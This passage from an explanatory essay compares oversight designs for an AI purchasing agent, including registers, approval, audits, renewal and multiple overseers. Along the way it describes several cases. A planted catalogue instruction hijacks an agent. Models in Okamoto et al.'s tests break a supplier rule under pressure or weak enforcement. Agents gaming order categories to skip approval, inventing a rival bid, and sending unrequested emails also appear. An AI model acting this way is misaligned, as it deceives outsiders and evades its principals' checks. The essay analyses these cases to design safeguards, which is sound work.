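Blycha and colleagues propose a more ambitious register in their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), published in November 2026. Each AI system would have an entry tied to at least one person or organisation that the law recognises. The entry would have "smart legal instruments" attached, which are contracts and rules that software can evaluate before the agent acts. A clause in an instrument could bring in the legislation and court decisions that apply at that moment.

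Suppose the purchasing agent is to buy a solvent that only licensed suppliers may sell. The software would look up the agent's entry in the register, confirm that the company had authorised such purchases, check the supplier's licence and record the result. If the licensing rule changed, the software would check the next order against the new rule. Cancelling the agent's registered authority would stop it wherever other parties checked the register, which cancelling an internal mandate could not do.

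A licence number is easier to check than whether the company took "reasonable care", which a court decides from all the circumstances, often years later. AULA would apply fixed rules to some clauses and interpret the meaning of others. Interpretation brings back the risk that Mandato avoids by keeping language models out of its decisions. A court could also disagree with the software's verdict and hold the company liable even though every check had passed.

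Blycha and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits, including the difficulty of drafting, continuing liability under ordinary law, and participants who stay outside the system. Criminals, for example, will not register their agents. The paper also leaves open who would govern the register, how attackers might exploit it and what legislation it would need. A central register would be a tempting target because a false entry could authorise a fraud and an outage could halt thousands of legitimate agents. Nobody has yet tested the design in practice.

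The paper's claim that existing institutions cannot manage agents' legal risks is too sweeping, since the Canadian tribunal readily held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot. The claim is stronger for chains like the one that sent a customer's drawings to a translation firm, where four parties each hold part of the evidence. A modest version of AULA might start with such chains, using shared records and a named company for each agent, and leave questions of reasonableness to courts.

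### When the principal is content

Most of the controls on the purchasing agent protect the furniture company, and they may not protect an outsider when the company likes the result. Suppose the agent falsely tells a steel dealer that a rival has offered $38,000, and the dealer cuts its price. The order is within the agent's mandate, and an auditor checking prices would praise it.

Loyalty makes this worse if it means serving the principal even when that harms others. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes a proposal by O'Keefe and coauthors for "law-following" AI, which would refuse illegal actions even when they advanced its principal's goals. The proposal would place legal duties directly on agents without necessarily making them legal persons. An agent trained this way might refuse to invent the rival bid. If it invented the bid anyway, the dealer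 would still need a person or company to sue.

Some harmful conduct is legal. The agent's mandate allows 200 requests for quotations a day. If most of them go to small workshops that spend an hour on each and never win an order, the company gets useful price information and the workshops lose the time. Kolt argues that the governance of agents should consider more interests than the user's, but somebody has to decide how much weight to give the workshops' interests. The agent should not decide that alone, and the head of purchasing has an interest in the answer.

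Outsiders first need to know whom they are dealing with. Riedl and Desai point out that agency law encourages agents to disclose their principal, so that the other side knows who is liable and can decide whether to do business. A workshop that knew the requests it received came from one company's software could ask for a fee, limit its replies or complain.

The law gives some outsiders a right to an answer whether or not the principal agrees. A rejected borrower can demand the lender's reasons. People can complain to public authorities about suspected breaches of the AI Act. For certain systems, including those whose provider also built the underlying model, the EU's AI Office can act on a complaint, demand records and explanations, inspect premises and impose fines. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents they need for their work through the national authorities.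 These rights and powers would not help a workshop annoyed by lawful requests for quotations.

The furniture company could fill part of that gap itself. Each request and order could include the address of someone outside the purchasing department who can read the agent's records and must answer within five working days. That person should also be able to require approval before the agent takes a certain type of action, because apologies alone wouldn't change what the agent does. A competitor could send complaints to slow the agent down, so a single ordinary complaint should get only a reply. A restriction should require evidence of serious harm or reports of the same problem from several unrelated people.

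## Three complete designs compared

The furniture company has to pay for all of these mechanisms together, so it should compare whole designs before choosing. The figures here are illustrative. In one month, the purchasing agent places 1,000 orders, of which 950 are small and 50 are large. A mistake loses $200 on a small order and $20,000 on a large one. One order in 100 is wrong, whatever its size, and checking an order before it goes out costs $15. A careful reviewer catches 90% of wrong orders, and a careless one catches 20%.

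| Design | Monthly cost, careful reviewer | Monthly cost, careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | $11,900 | $11,900 |
| Approval for every order | $16,190 | $24,520 |
| Approval for large orders only | $3,650 | $10,650 |

The $3,650 consists of $750 for 50 checks, $1,000 for the wrong large orders that the reviewer misses and $1,900 for mistakes in small orders. Requiring approval for every order would cost more than it saves even with a perfect reviewer, because 1,000 checks cost $15,000 and all the mistakes cost $11,900. Checking a small order prevents an average loss of $1.80, so the check is worthwhile only if it costs less than that.

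The two columns may also understate the difference between the designs, because someone who reads 50 orders carefully could become careless when asked to read 1,000. The company would then be choosing between $3,650 and $24,520. *Oversight Has a Capacity* describes a simulation that assumes reviewers tire, in which sending every action to a person let more dangerous ones through than sending about two thirds.

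Averages can make the design without approval look safer than it is. In about 60% of months, none of the 50 large orders would be wrong, and the company would lose only around $1,900. The chance of three such months in a row is 22%, and after that someone may well propose dropping approval permanently. With a careful reviewer, a wrong large order gets through in about 5% of months, compared with 40% without approval.

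Some evidence suggests that selective checks need not slow an agent much. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) used simulated errands to test Fo, a personal assistant made by their company, Wajo AI. Fo's guardrails hold some messages until the user agrees and remove private details from others. In tasks that encouraged Fo to go beyond the user's wishes, the guardrails raised the share of runs without a violation from 88% to 94%. The completion rate for ordinary errands changed by only half a percentage point. When going ahead was the right choice, Fo did so in 91% of runs with the guardrails and 93% without them.

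Fo still tried to send much the same unrequested emails, so the guardrails improved its conduct but not its judgement. In most of the messages it changed, the privacy guardrail removed something the user had asked to share, such as travel dates. The completion scores did not reflect these removals. The vendor also ran these tests on its own product, with simulated users who might answer questions more patiently than real ones.

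### Adding audit and renewal

The comparison so far treats each mistake as separate, but an agent can repeat the same mistake many times. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that reads a supplier's catalogue page containing a planted instruction to treat a rival's quotations as unavailable. The agent then pays 20% above the market price forty times before the monthly review. If the furniture company's agent did this on orders for $1,000 worth of goods, the company would overpay by $200 an order, or $8,000 in total. Requiring approval for large orders would not prevent this, because each order would be small.

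A weekly audit of 25 random small orders could limit the loss. If ten small orders a week are overpriced, each sample has about a 66% chance of including one. The company would discover the problem after 15 bad orders on average instead of 40, which would save $5,000. At $5 a record, the audit costs $500 a month, so it is worthwhile if such a fault occurs more than once in ten months.

Renewal guards against faults in the mandate itself, such as the continued approval of a supplier that is now close to bankruptcy. An order to that supplier is within the mandate, so an approver or auditor who compares orders with the mandate would let it pass. A fault that costs $400 a day would cost $146,000 over a year if nobody reconsidered the mandate. With a review every 20 days that always caught the fault, it would cost at most $8,000.

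Suppose a run of overpriced orders begins once every five months, and grants go out of date as often as in the earlier renewal example. With a careful reviewer, the complete designs then cost:

| Monthly cost | No approval | Approval for every order | Approval for large orders only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate mistakes and approvals | $11,900 | $16,190 | $3,650 |
| Repeated mistakes and weekly audit | $1,100 | About $0 | $1,100 |
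| Outdated grants and renewal | $1,200 | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Total | $14,200 | $17,390 | $5,950 |

A careful reviewer who reads every order would usually stop a series of overpriced orders at the first one, so the second design doesn't need a weekly audit to catch them. It is still the most expensive of the three designs, and would become the cheapest only if small orders were much riskier or checks much cheaper.

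### Which mechanisms can replace one another

Approval and audit can serve the same purpose if the company can undo an order. Suppose a wrong order of steel costs the company $2,000 if nobody notices it, but $100 if the company returns the steel within two weeks. One order in 100 is wrong, and the approver and the auditor each catch 90% of wrong orders. An audit costs only $5 an order because it causes no delay and refuses no good orders.

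| Average cost per order | Supplier accepts returns | Supplier refuses returns |
|---|---|---|
| No check | $20 | $20 |
| Approval | $17 | $17 |
| Audit within two weeks | $7.90 | $25 |

If the company can return the steel, it should audit the purchase and skip approval. Otherwise, the audit finds the mistake too late to recover the money, though it may still prevent the next one.

A company can sometimes make an action reversible. Safin and Balta (2026) point out in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* that reversibility depends on the action and not on who authorises it, so a manager's signature does not make an order for cut glass easier to cancel. They recommend "write staging", in which an agent creates a draft or pending record that takes effect only when someone commits it. The furniture company could ask its steel dealer to treat each order as a reservation until four o'clock. A cooling-off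 period, which Reid and colleagues suggest for online marketplaces, would also give the company time to cancel. Both arrangements delay the final commitment, but the agent can do other work in the meantime.

Safin and Balta also describe a public office whose agent classifies incoming documents and emails them to the responsible unit. The designers considered having an expert confirm every classification, but as accuracy improved, they sent only low-confidence cases to an expert. A unit that received the wrong document could notice the mistake, so errors were fairly easy to correct. However, Safin and Balta give no error rates, so the example does not show that reviewing only those cases was safe.

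Other mechanisms are nearly useless alone. An auditor needs records to examine, a grant to compare them with, and someone who can suspend the agent if there is a problem. If the auditor finds the overpriced orders in a weekly audit but nobody has the authority to act until the month-end meeting, the company spends $500 and still loses $8,000. Suspension requires staff who can take over the orders, and renewal requires the audit's findings.

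Telling an agent about a weak audit can make its conduct worse. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve language models act as a purchasing bot that was supposed to keep costs down. The cheapest toner supplier charged $2,800, while the cheapest with an environmental certificate charged $5,200. When told that the state required certified suppliers, Gemini 3 Flash always recommended one. When also told that an audit was unlikely to flag a violation and that the fine was $2,400, it recommended one in only 34% of runs. When told instead that detection was likely and the fine was $7,200, it always complied.

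Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. A small penalty can look like a price for breaking the rule. Nine of the other eleven models still complied at least 84% of the time when told about the small fine, so the effect depends heavily on the model. A company should test for it before putting audit rates or fines into an agent's instructions.

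### When overseers multiply

A company that adds a new control after every incident can end up with too many. If five checks each independently refuse 2% of good orders, together they refuse 9.6%, or about 95 orders a month. Sorting out each refusal costs $100, so the monthly total is about $9,500, which is most of what the company would lose with no approval at all.

Tallam proposes directly measuring how much controls hinder an agent. A deployer would record how often controls block legitimate actions and how much delay they add relative to the time the action itself takes. It would also track the share of actions referred to a person, which can be too high or too low. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that even effective oversight can undermine the main reason for using an agent, its ability to work on its own.

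Overseers cause a different problem when they want different things. *Pathologies of Accountability* (Koppell, 2005), a study of ICANN, the organisation that administers the internet's domain names, calls this problem "multiple accountabilities disorder". It distinguishes five meanings of accountability, and each overseer at the furniture company might have a different one in mind. The auditor might want full records (transparency), while the finance director wants someone to bear the consequences (liability), the head of purchasing wants obedience (controllability), the lawyers want compliance with the rules (responsibility) and the workshop wants its timber by Friday (responsiveness). An organisation with the disorder swings between these demands and ends up satisfying nobody.

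Later research suggests that conflicting demands matter more than the number of overseers. In *Dissecting multiple accountabilities*, Aleksovska and Schillemans (2022) gave 270 Dutch regulators realistic invented cases. Multiple overseers and conflicting demands both made the regulators more likely to procrastinate or seek help, but conflicting demands had the stronger effect.

*Conflictual Accountability* (Schillemans, Overman and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the heads of public agencies in seven countries. Nearly all answered to many overseers, but only about half thought these overseers wanted different things. Where agency heads saw such conflict, ministries sent more senior people to meetings with the agency, and both sides put more effort into gathering information. The survey cannot show that conflict caused this, since politically sensitive work might attract both conflicting demands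 and senior officials.

Overlapping oversight can also help. Schillemans and Bovens (2011), in *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability*, studied five Dutch agencies that answered to both a supervisory board and a ministry. They looked for seven harms that other scholars had predicted, including paralysis, blame games and a climate of fault-finding. They found neither paralysis nor a climate of fault-finding, but senior staff lost time and there was some blame-shifting. In one case, an official admitted that the ministry had wrongly blamed a board. The boards also gave ministries extra information and early warning of trouble.

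Schillemans and Bovens think the problems stayed mild because the ministry clearly ranked above the board and won when they disagreed. The boards were also friendly to the agencies, so the result may not hold for overseers who compete to find faults. The furniture company could likewise decide in advance whose instruction the agent follows when the workshop wants speed and the finance department wants three quotations.

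An AI agent may respond to conflict differently from the Dutch regulators. In Okamoto and colleagues' experiment, the bot rarely put off the decision. It usually followed one overseer and neglected another. When a board policy put cost first, compliance in five of the twelve models fell to between 0% and 4%. When an employee pleaded an urgent deadline and the instructions described weak enforcement, no model complied more than 9% of the time. An added instruction to obey all laws, whatever the user asked, fully restored compliance in only one model.

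These tests used a softer wording that mentioned the regulation without telling the bot to follow it, which may partly explain the poor results. Most of the models were also open-weight models rather than the strongest available. Still, the software that controls orders should enforce a legal limit, so that neither a board policy nor a hurried employee's instructions can lead the agent to break it.

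Audits could catch many of the remaining violations, because in 96% of them the bot mentioned the rule in its stated reasoning and then recommended an uncertified supplier anyway. Asking the bot to double-check its answer often corrected a violation and seldom spoiled a compliant answer, though one model, GLM 4.7 Flash, tended to do the reverse. Automating this check would cost far less than a person's approval, so the company could try it on small orders.

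### Fitting the design to the task

Tomašev and colleagues draw on contingency theory, which holds that no organisational structure is best everywhere. They list eleven features of a task that affect how it should be delegated, including reversibility and ease of verification. Those two features and speed largely determine which controls suit an agent. If an action can be undone, its review can wait for a later audit. If software can verify the outcome, a person may not need to check it. If an action must happen within milliseconds, a person has no time to review it first.

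| Task | Can the effects be undone? | How easy is it to verify? | How long can it wait? | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding in a test environment | Yes | Software can run many of the tests | Until release | A closed environment and review before release |
| Routine purchases | Usually | Price is easy, suitability harder | Hours or days | Quotas and audits, with approval for large final orders |
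| Prescribing | Often not | A physician has to judge | Usually hours | Approval first, relaxed as evidence builds up |
| Trading | Only by trading again, perhaps at a loss | Size is easy, quality hard | Often less than a second | Automatic limits |

A coding agent in a test environment can work without approvals because the company can discard whatever it breaks. Releasing the code to customers needs separate permission. Before release, someone should run tests the agent has not seen, since it may have written code that passes the known tests but fails in use. All this assumes the test environment is isolated, which PocketOS's was not.

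The third design fits routine purchases well. Safin and Balta's example of the most difficult kind of deployment is an agent that carries out a whole procurement process, because it changes official records at every step without anyone's approval. The furniture company limits this problem by letting its agent complete small purchases alone but only draft large ones.

Prior approval suits prescribing better than purchasing. A patient cannot undo taking a harmful dose, a physician can often recognise a bad prescription before the patient takes the medicine, and most patients can wait a few hours. Supervision can then loosen separately for each group of medicines, as in Utah's refill pilot. Some harm appears only weeks later, and the approving physician may never learn of it, so the company should also contact a random sample of patients.

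A trading agent moves too fast for a person to approve each trade, so it needs automatic limits like those Knight Capital failed to connect. People can still approve the strategy and the limits beforehand and audit the trades afterwards. A tight limit would also interrupt some good strategies during ordinary market swings, so the firm has to decide how much profit it will give up for the protection.

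Tomašev and colleagues describe a "complexity floor", below which tasks are too small to justify the work of arranging and checking a delegation. For tasks whose results are too hard to verify, they propose splitting the work until each part can be checked. An agent asked to furnish a laboratory could submit the measurements, drawings and price quotes separately. Someone would still have to check the parts against each other, because a bench could be correctly drawn and fairly priced but too wide for the door.

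### The case against tailoring

Tailored designs are harder to run. If the company sorts orders by four kinds of goods, three price bands and whether the supplier accepts returns, it has 24 categories, and someone has to write and update a rule for each. The categories also divide the evidence, as Utah's medicine groups do, so it could take years to gather enough evidence about a rarely used one. The twelve models in Okamoto and colleagues' experiment failed under different pressures, so rules tuned to one model may not suit its replacement.

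Honest sorting errors do limited damage. If the company mistakes five of its 50 large orders for small ones and does not check them, its monthly cost rises by $825, to $4,475. Deliberate gaming is much worse. If a dishonest supplier splits large invoices to keep them below the threshold, and every wrong large order escapes approval as a result, the company pays about $750 for checks that catch nothing. Its total cost is then around $12,650, more than it would pay with no approval at all.

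An agent could exploit the categories too. If its developer rewards it for finishing quickly, it may learn to describe orders in whatever way avoids approval. The company can make this harder by using its own catalogue to classify orders, adding up its weekly purchases from each supplier, and auditing some of the orders that the rules treat as small.

Tailored rules are harder for outsiders to check. A regulator can look for signatures to confirm that a physician approved every prescription. A rule that requires approval "where the risk justifies it" can be disputed in every case, and the company knows far more about the risks than the regulator does. The company could also choose lenient categories for itself and call them good risk management.

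Approving every order in the monthly comparison costs $12,540 more than approving only the large ones. That is too much to pay for a simple rule when the company bears nearly all the losses. It may be reasonable when patients or other outsiders would bear them and have no other way to check what the company does. For purchases, the company could get most of the savings with one published rule requiring a person to approve every order that is above $5,000 or cannot be returned. Its auditor could check that the rule was followed using the invoices and the suppliers' return terms, without relying on the company's own estimate of the risk.
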